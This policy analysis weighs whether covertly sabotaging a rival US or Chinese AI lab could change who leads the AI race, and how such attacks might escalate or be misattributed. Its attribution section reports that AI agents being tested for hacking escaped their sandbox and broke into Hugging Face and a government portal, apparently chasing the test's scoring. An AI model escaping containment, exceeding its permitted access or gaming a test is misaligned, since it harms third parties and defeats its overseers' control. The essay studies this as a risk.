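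Losing three weeks of one training run may delay the whole programme by less than three weeks, because other researchers continue their experiments and the company can put more chips on the repeat run. The delay could also be longer, because a frightened laboratory may stop unaffected work to search for sabotage, as the Iranians did at Natanz. It might rebuild its systems and investigate its staff before it trains anything else.

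### What it would take to change who leads

Estimates of how far China trails the frontier vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap at only 2.7 per cent, but that is a difference in performance and doesn't convert into months.

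The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many test scores into one scale, which allows a rough conversion from a gap in scores to a gap in time. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 157.3. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap of 5.2 points equals about 4.4 months of progress. Release dates give the same gap, as Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 19 weeks after the first American model with at least as high a score. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the American lead may now be longer.

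The table compares some possible losses with that lead and with the seven-month average. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that one laboratory accounts for all American progress, that this laboratory makes no progress while it recovers, and that China keeps improving at its present rate.

| Loss to the leader | ECI points | Share of a 4.4-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
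|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious halt, about one day | 0.04 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Hidden fault found after three weeks | 0.8 | 16% | 10% |
| Whole 90-day run | 3.5 | 67% | 42% |
| Six months | 7 | 136% | 86% |

A saboteur would need to cause seven separate three-week losses to erase the shorter lead, and eleven to erase the longer one. The laboratory would surely have changed its security well before the seventh. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it causes a six-month delay, the figure in the last row, but even that would not quite close the average gap.

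A three-week delay would also be invisible from outside, because a loss of 0.8 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for Kimi K3, for example, runs from 154.7 to 159.7.

Sabotage would cause the longest delay if one laboratory accounted for all American progress. OpenAI's best model in the September data scored 161.7, only 0.8 points less than Claude Fable 5. If an attack stopped Anthropic completely, OpenAI would take the lead, and the United States would have lost about three weeks. To draw level, China would have to stop both companies for more than four months, because the models they had already released would still exist. Google would also be improving during that time, and its best model, at 157.1, was already about level with Kimi K3.

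An American saboteur would face the same problem in China. Alibaba's best model was 0.9 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's was 2.2 points behind. Stopping Moonshot would set China back by less than a month.

These scores cover only released models. A secret project might be far ahead of everything on the list, with no other company close enough to take its place if it were sabotaged. It would be a much better target and is also the sort most likely to frighten a rival, but the rival would have to know about it first.

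If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times faster, a three-week fault would lose the leader as much progress as a 30-week fault at the old rate. But the follower would still be 134 days from starting the same process, so the fault would leave the leader 113 days ahead.

Those 21 days would matter if the leader needed, say, 120 days to get too far ahead to catch, but not if it needed only 60. A government couldn't know the real figure in advance, so it couldn't tell whether a three-week delay was worth losing a good source. CFR thinks the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their development. If so, a saboteur would need a longer delay each year.

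### The case that AI projects are fragile

*AI Sovereignty* presents a University of Maryland and Sandia model in which a country's AI capability depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. These take different lengths of time to build up, and a shortage of any one holds back the others. For example, a country can have plenty of chips but lack the power or water to run them.

Damage therefore matters most when it hits resources a programme is already short of. For example, suppose a site has enough power for 100,000 chips but owns only 80,000. Losing a tenth of its power would still leave enough to run every chip, but losing a tenth of its chips would cut its computing by a tenth. A saboteur would cause the longest delay by targeting something both scarce and slow to replace, such as transformers or, in China, the best chips. Skilled workers are another example, since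 training them is slow and expensive in the model.

The model helps identify weak points, but it doesn't estimate how many months attacking any of them would delay a rival. It also leaves out efficiency gains, which could let a damaged programme do more with its remaining chips.

The main evidence that AI programmes are fragile is that they depend on a small number of large sites and suppliers. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sites as large as Project Rainier, in Indiana, are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Delaney agrees that computing power is very centralised and fairly easy to destroy. Several companies also rely on the same chipmakers, so damage to one supplier could slow all of them, possibly including companies in the attacker's own country.

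Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that protecting a project against all this would take time and effort away from competing. This could delay the project more than an attack would. To use invented numbers again, if security checks made a laboratory's researchers 10 per cent slower for two years, it would lose 2.4 months, which is more than it would lose to three hidden faults of three weeks each. But a laboratory takes such precautions because it knows about the danger, so fear of sabotage can cause this delay even if no operation succeeds.

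### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The March 2026 attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are the best available evidence of how long physical damage to a data centre can last. Drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* treats the strikes in the Emirates as deliberate, but Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, could not confirm at the time whether Iran had aimed at Amazon.

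*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes damage to the buildings and their power supply, and further damage from the water used to fight the fires. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

Amazon's backup arrangements failed because they were all in the same area. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", each a separate data centre or group of data centres, which can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, which standard recovery plans hadn't allowed for.

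Recovery was slow:

- On 3 March AWS warned that it would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).
- On 30 April AWS expected it to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).
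- Also in April, trouble at a second zone in Bahrain put that whole region out of service.
- In September AWS said that it couldn't restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the zones in the Emirates. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Parts of the system were still down after more than six months, longer than the American lead over Kimi K3. The first strikes caused only part of this outage. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site later in the war.

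The customers recovered much faster than the buildings. In March, AWS had advised those in Bahrain to move, and most had done so before the region went down in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it only in the damaged sites. A laboratory with copies of its model in another country would keep the model even if it lost the building.

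A company whose training site was sabotaged might have nowhere else to continue training. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of matching AI chips with very fast connections between them, so it can't be moved to ordinary servers almost anywhere, as a bank's software can. A company with only one such site would have to wait for repairs or persuade someone else to give up theirs.

This was an open attack during a war, so it is poor evidence of what covert sabotage could do. It does show how much delay a saboteur gives up by staying hidden, since missiles and drones delayed Amazon by months and a hidden fault might delay a laboratory by weeks. The attacks may also have delayed projects they did not hit. The Emirates is reconsidering a major AI data centre project and may spread it over several sites or put parts of it underground. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, which was expected to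 take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex there, had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The talks may have stalled for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

### The case that they are resilient

Amazon's customers showed that ordinary computing can move elsewhere quickly, but it is less clear that frontier training can. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can increasingly spread training across several sites, though a run might be slower if those sites are far apart.

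Large AI companies have some spare capacity. The supplement to *AI Sovereignty* assumes that training servers run 80 per cent of the time and servers handling customer requests run 40 per cent of the time. A company that lost a training site could switch some customer-facing chips to training. It would lose revenue and annoy customers, but a government that thought the race was nearly over would probably cover the loss or order the switch.

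Several companies are also close to the front, as the September scores show. Each has its own newest methods, which it doesn't share, and an intruder who damages one company's files doesn't affect the others.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would limit the loss further. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in scores is 8 points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. So even a laboratory that lost every copy of its own model could start from an open-weight one and be four to seven months behind where it had been. An American laboratory might hesitate to build on a Chinese model after an attack that it blamed on China, but it would still have its researchers and their methods, and could train a new model.

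The evidence suggests that an AI programme is more resilient to damaged files than to destroyed equipment. This weakens the case for covert sabotage as a first step, because the damage that is easiest to hide is also the damage a laboratory can repair most quickly.

### What AI does for attackers and defenders

AI could make sabotage easier than it was in Stuxnet's time. Withers (2025) says in the CNAS report *Tipping the Scales* that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, mainly by letting them monitor large networks and respond at once. Withers gives several reasons why that could change, but not all of them apply to a saboteur trying to get into an AI laboratory.

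One reason is that the most capable models are expensive to run, so a defender may not be able to afford to have them check every machine, while an attacker can point them at one weak spot. But a frontier laboratory, unlike most defenders, has enormous computing power and can use its newest model before anyone outside has seen it.

Withers also expects AI systems to carry out whole attacks without people. A sophisticated attack now takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which Withers thinks helps to explain why cyber attacks helped Russia so little in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automation would help a cyber command with too few skilled operators. It would matter even more to a government that discovered a rival's breakthrough late, because that government might no longer have to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

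Withers argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, since attackers who don't mind collateral damage have less to lose from mistakes. But a covert saboteur does mind, because an AI agent that enters the wrong system by mistake could reveal the operation and waste a year of spying.

Withers concludes that the balance between attack and defence is "not predetermined" and will differ from tool to tool. That seems right, and the balance probably favours whichever country has the better models. In preliminary results, a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 did significantly worse on cyber tasks than the most recent frontier models. If China had to rely on its own models, it would be attacking laboratories that had better ones, though it could also steal a better model or get access to one through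 a front company. The United States would have the advantage in both attack and defence, but as the leader it would have less need to sabotage anyone.

The British institute also tests models on "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a particular 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

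That is a change from 2025, when Withers wrote that models did better in controlled tests than in actual operations. But it doesn't settle whether a model could sabotage a defended laboratory. The range had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A laboratory has a security team, and a covert operation fails if the team notices it. The tests could also understate the danger, because a state would give the model expert human help and let it try for months.

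Cyber ranges also measure only whether a model can break in and take control, whereas a saboteur's aim is to delay the laboratory. The length of the delay depends on how soon engineers notice the fault and how much work they can recover. A more informative test would have the model sabotage a small training run on the range while engineers monitored it, and count the days they lost.

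## Whether sabotage would stay secret and short of war

Sabotage that delayed an AI laboratory by a few weeks would probably not start a war, even if the victim worked out who was responsible. There is no good evidence on whether sabotage serious enough to decide the race would start one. Either kind would be hard to keep secret for long, because many of the people who might find traces of it work for private companies.

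### Why leaders like secrecy

Austin Carson, a political scientist, explains in *Secret Wars* (2018) why governments hide military action from the public even when they can't hide it from each other. After an open attack, the victim's leaders look weak to voters, generals and allies if they do nothing, and the attacker's leaders look weak if they back down. If the attack is hidden from the public, either side can hold back without having to explain itself.

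The Korean War is one of his main cases. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. The Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms, flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings, and had orders to stay away from the front line and the sea, where the Americans might capture a downed pilot. American intelligence soon heard them speaking Russian over the radio. American officials kept quiet because they feared the public would demand action against the Soviet Union. The two nuclear powers shot down each other's aircraft for more than two years without either admitting it.

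An American president who sabotaged a Chinese laboratory could hope that Beijing would similarly help keep it secret. Xi Jinping might prefer to remove the intruders quietly rather than admit that the Americans had ruined his country's best model, especially if he had no good way to retaliate.

But in Korea the two governments controlled nearly all the evidence. An AI company has employees, customers, investors and outside security consultants, any of whom might talk. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have generally had four business days to disclose a cyber attack once they decide it matters to investors. The US attorney general can delay this if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. An attack on a frontier laboratory would suit that exception, but the government would have to know about the attack and want to hide it.

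Beijing has more control than Washington over what its companies say, so an American attack in China is more likely to remain a secret between the two governments than a Chinese attack in the United States. But neither government controls foreign security researchers, and a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet.

### Threats need publicity

Secrecy makes sabotage safer to carry out but harder to threaten. As Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), a state can parade a missile without making it less useful, but if it shows a rival how it would get into the rival's network, the rival fixes the vulnerability. So the state says nothing, and the rival may push ahead in a confrontation it would have avoided if it had known how exposed it was.

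A state can try to get around this by hinting. In June 2019 David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in the New York Times that the United States had put potentially crippling malware into Russia's electricity grid, partly as a warning. National Security Council officials told the paper that they had no security concerns about the details of its reporting, which suggests that they didn't mind Moscow reading them. Donald Trump called the story untrue. If it was a warning, Russia learned that an attack was possible but not where to look for the malware.

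A hinted threat of cyber sabotage works better against a national grid, which has thousands of substations to search, than against a laboratory. A laboratory that took the hint seriously could pause its training run, check its machines and change its passwords within days. The state that made the threat might then be unable to carry it out.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study this choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), mainly with Cold War examples. They argue that states reveal a secret capability more readily if they have others like it and if the rival would struggle to counter it. It makes sense for a government with ten ways into a laboratory to give one away, but not for a government with only one. But the laboratory's owners can't tell how many ways in a government has, so a bluff and a real threat look much the same to them.

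A state that wants to frighten a rival out of racing would therefore do better to threaten an attack it can show it is able to carry out, such as an air strike. Covert sabotage suits a state that has given up on persuading the rival and just wants to slow it down.

### How often cyber attacks have escalated

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness made one of the first systematic counts of cyber attacks between rival states in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014). They searched public records for attacks by one government on the other in 126 pairs of states with a history of hostility. They found about 110 incidents, involving only 20 of the pairs, and grouped them into 45 disputes. Most did little damage, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that states were holding back.

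*The Impact of Cyber Conflict on International Interactions* (2016) compared cyber incidents with weekly measures of how friendly or hostile each pair of governments was. Most incidents made no detectable difference to relations. The main exception was denial of service, flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. This is technically crude, but customers and journalists notice it at once. Visibility therefore seems to have mattered more than sophistication, which supports Carson's argument about secrecy.

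Experiments suggest that people's reactions to an attack depend on the method as well as the damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to hypothetical attacks with comparable consequences, randomly varying whether the attacker used computers or conventional weapons. People were less willing to answer a cyber attack with force. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that stops a conflict from spreading from one kind of weapon to another.

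In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed invented television reports of attacks to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only cyber attacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. A ruined training run kills nobody, so on this evidence the public would probably not demand bombing in return. The public wouldn't make the decision, but the officials and other experts who played Schneider's war games didn't retaliate for large cyber attacks either, though the games placed them in an open crisis and they had other reasons to be careful.

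Erica and Shawn Lonergan's earlier work explains why cyber attacks are awkward tools for escalation. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), they argue that such attacks can also help to calm a crisis, because a leader who orders one instead of an air strike shows the other side that he chose not to kill anyone. The American operation against Iran in June 2019 is a good example. The argument applies poorly to sabotaging a laboratory in peacetime, because there would be no crisis to calm until the sabotage caused one.

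States have occasionally responded to hacking with bombs. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using to attempt a cyber attack. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking probably added little to the violence.

In a similar dispute a year later, Iran and Israel used cyber attacks but did not bomb each other. Israeli officials said that hackers had tried to interfere with the country's water system in April 2020. Two weeks later, a cyber attack caused chaos at the Iranian port of Shahid Rajaee, and the Washington Post reported that Israel was responsible.

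### Why an AI programme might be different

All this evidence has the same weakness. Governments mostly launch cyber attacks that they expect to get away with, so a low rate of escalation among those attacks is a poor guide to how often the ones they considered too dangerous would have escalated.

The sample is also small. Even if none of the 45 disputes caused a war and each was a fair test, the data can't rule out a risk of 6.5 per cent per dispute, which would be alarming between two nuclear powers. At that level of risk, all 45 disputes would still pass without war about one time in twenty (0.935^45 ≈ 0.05). A later version of the dataset runs to 2020 and has more than 400 incidents, which makes a high average risk less believable. But hardly any of those incidents threatened a government's survival, and none involved a technology that leaders thought would decide which country dominates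 the century.

If leaders did think that about AI, they might react to a sabotaged training run as they would to an attack on their nuclear forces. They might also see it as the start of a larger attack and wonder what else the intruders could disable.

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis argue that cyber attacks are a "pressure release" in calm times but can become dangerous in an acute crisis, because each side then fears an imminent attack and has a reason to strike first. An AI race that both governments thought was nearly over would be much closer to an acute crisis than to ordinary rivalry, even if no troops were moving.

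The victim's response would depend largely on whether it was ahead. A leader that lost three weeks but still expected to win would have good reason to repair the damage and say nothing, because it might lose its whole lead in a war. A country that was behind and had lost its best chance of catching up would have less to lose from a war. An American attack on a Chinese laboratory is therefore probably more dangerous than a Chinese attack on an American one, at least while the United States is ahead.

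How well evidence from past incidents applies also depends on the amount of damage. It applies fairly well to a hidden fault that delays a laboratory by days or weeks, but nobody has a dataset of peacetime cases in which rivals destroyed each other's chips or repeatedly wrecked several companies' training.

### Mistaking a spy for a saboteur

A government could also provoke a crisis without sabotaging anything, as Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later worked in the White House, argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He starts from the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations, in which one state arms to protect itself and frightens its neighbour into arming too.

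In Buchanan's account, breaking into a well-defended network takes a long time, so a state that might want to attack one later has to get in early. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in, since the best way to learn what foreign hackers are planning is to read their files. He describes the NSA doing this to Chinese military hackers. A state that finds an intruder in its network can't be sure which purpose the intruder had, or that the purpose won't change later. The prudent response is to assume the worst and, usually, to break into the other side's networks in return. Both states may end up less secure, although neither meant to attack.

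The American response to the SolarWinds intrusion shows that a discovered cyber operation can prompt talk of war without leading to one. In December 2020 investigators found that hackers had got into government departments and companies through an update to widely used network software. The evidence pointed to spying, but Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war" by Russia. When Joe Biden announced sanctions the following April, the White House said that Russia's foreign intelligence service had gained the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. American officials therefore treated the access as a possible means of sabotage, but they responded by expelling ten diplomats and imposing financial penalties, without using military force.

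Analysts can sometimes work out an intruder's purpose from the choice of target. The Volt Typhoon hackers alarmed American agencies partly because they broke into small utilities, which had few secrets worth stealing. Breaking into an AI laboratory would not reveal the intruder's purpose in this way, because a laboratory has both valuable secrets and a training run that a rival might want to wreck. Chinese engineers who found the NSA on the machines that hold their checkpoints could reasonably suspect either theft or sabotage.

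This makes spying a less safe alternative for a worried state than it looks. It still has large advantages over sabotage, because the victim loses no work and both countries are used to finding each other's spies. But if the victim discovered the spies in the last weeks of a race, it might act before learning what they intended to do.

### What Iran did after Stuxnet

Iran didn't respond to Stuxnet with missiles. It may have responded with cyber attacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company, though its reasons for both are uncertain.

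The bank attacks lasted from December 2011 until the middle of 2013. In March 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two computer companies, which the prosecutors said acted for Iran's government, including the Revolutionary Guards. According to the indictment, the attackers flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly banks, on at least 176 days. Hundreds of thousands of customers couldn't reach their accounts, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars on repairs. None of the seven has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

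On 15 August 2012, malware known as Shamoon wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. It replaced files with part of a picture of a burning American flag. Aramco kept pumping oil because the malware didn't reach the machines that control production. American officials blamed Iran.

Neither attack came with a credible public explanation. A group that claimed the bank attacks said it was protesting against an American-made film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. Another group claimed the Aramco attack and complained of Saudi conduct in countries such as Syria and Bahrain. If Iran was behind both groups, it hid its role much as the makers of Stuxnet did.

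The best evidence of a motive is an internal NSA document from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. In it, the NSA reported that intercepted communications indicated the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. The NSA linked the Aramco attack to a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, and thought Iran had shown that it could learn from what others did to it.

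So the NSA believed that Iran had retaliated for a campaign that included Stuxnet. The claim that Stuxnet in particular was the cause is an inference. "Western activities" could also cover the killing of nuclear scientists, and the United States and Europe were cutting Iran's banks off from the world economy during the same months. Banks would be an obvious target for a government answering financial sanctions.

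If this was retaliation, it came at least a year after Iran had found the worm, and it hit companies that had nothing to do with Natanz. That is moderately reassuring about the risk of war, but less so for companies. China has better hackers than Iran had in 2012 and already has access to some American infrastructure, so it could respond to an attack on one of its laboratories by hitting a target well outside the AI industry, such as a hospital group or a port.

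The United States apparently didn't retaliate openly for the bank attacks either, apart from the indictments three years later. Both governments let a series of damaging acts pass without a military response, which is what Carson's theory would predict. But neither thought its future depended on a thousand centrifuges or a week of online banking.

### Working out who did it

Investigators usually identify hackers by the tools they reuse, the servers they rent, the hours they work and the mistakes they make. Governments also spy on the suspects. After hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within 25 days. Many outside experts were unconvinced because the published evidence was thin. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. A government with that kind of access may know who attacked it but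 be unable to prove it without exposing its source.

Attackers can also leave false clues. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky Lab found that someone had forged some of the evidence. American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence more than two and a half years after the attack.

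AI systems make some of the usual clues to who carried out an attack less useful, because they can work at any hour and write new tools for each job. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Someone who traced one of those intrusions to Claude could have wrongly blamed the United States, because Anthropic is an American company.

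In July 2026, without anybody ordering them to, AI agents from the American company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had put them in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* recounts that they escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face in search of help with the test.

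The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. So for about a week, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who had done it.

Nonzero says that the agents found the answer they were looking for. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, rather than in stealing the answers. Both accounts could be true, but they show how hard it can be to establish an intruder's purpose, even with the company's help.

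If the agents had instead broken into a laboratory in Hangzhou and damaged a training run, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to computers run by OpenAI, America's best-known AI company. The US government would have truthfully denied responsibility, but the Chinese government would have had little reason to believe it. Judging by the dates of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI couldn't have offered the real explanation for the first week. No such attack on a Chinese laboratory is publicly known.

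Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, has raised a similar worry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as saying that, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately. The same article reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal as well as Hugging Face.

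A saboteur could use this confusion to pass off a deliberate attack as the work of an escaped agent. But the excuse would be hard to maintain, because a real escape leaves logs and the company's staff would know whether a test had been running that week. If Beijing asked for the logs, Washington would have to forge them or refuse to share them. It might also refuse after a real accident, because the logs would reveal what the company's best model can do.

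This uncertainty can give a saboteur time before anyone retaliates, but it also means that a government that isn't sabotaging anything could face retaliation for something a company's software did by accident.

### The incident channel

The two governments have agreed to set up a way to talk about such accidents. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

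China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, led the session. They were due to hold the next round on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. There is no public confirmation that this second round took place or that the incident channel is working.

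Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and never to let AI take major military action on its own, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even if both leaders keep to the agreement, it wouldn't prevent covert sabotage, because a person would order the attack.

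Bessent wants the channel to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an intrusion that used AI.

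Bessent's description suggests a channel for admitting accidents. That would have been useful if OpenAI's agents had hit a Chinese company, at least once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It would be much less useful to a victim of sabotage, because the saboteur would have strong reason to lie when asked. The officials answering might not know the truth either, since finance and trade officials lead the dialogue and governments don't usually tell them about covert operations.

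Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama's administration used a line to Moscow, set up three years earlier for cyber incidents, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

A working channel would also give both governments something to lose from covert sabotage. If Beijing discovered that Washington had secretly wrecked a Chinese training run, it would have little reason to believe Washington the next time it said an AI agent had escaped by accident.
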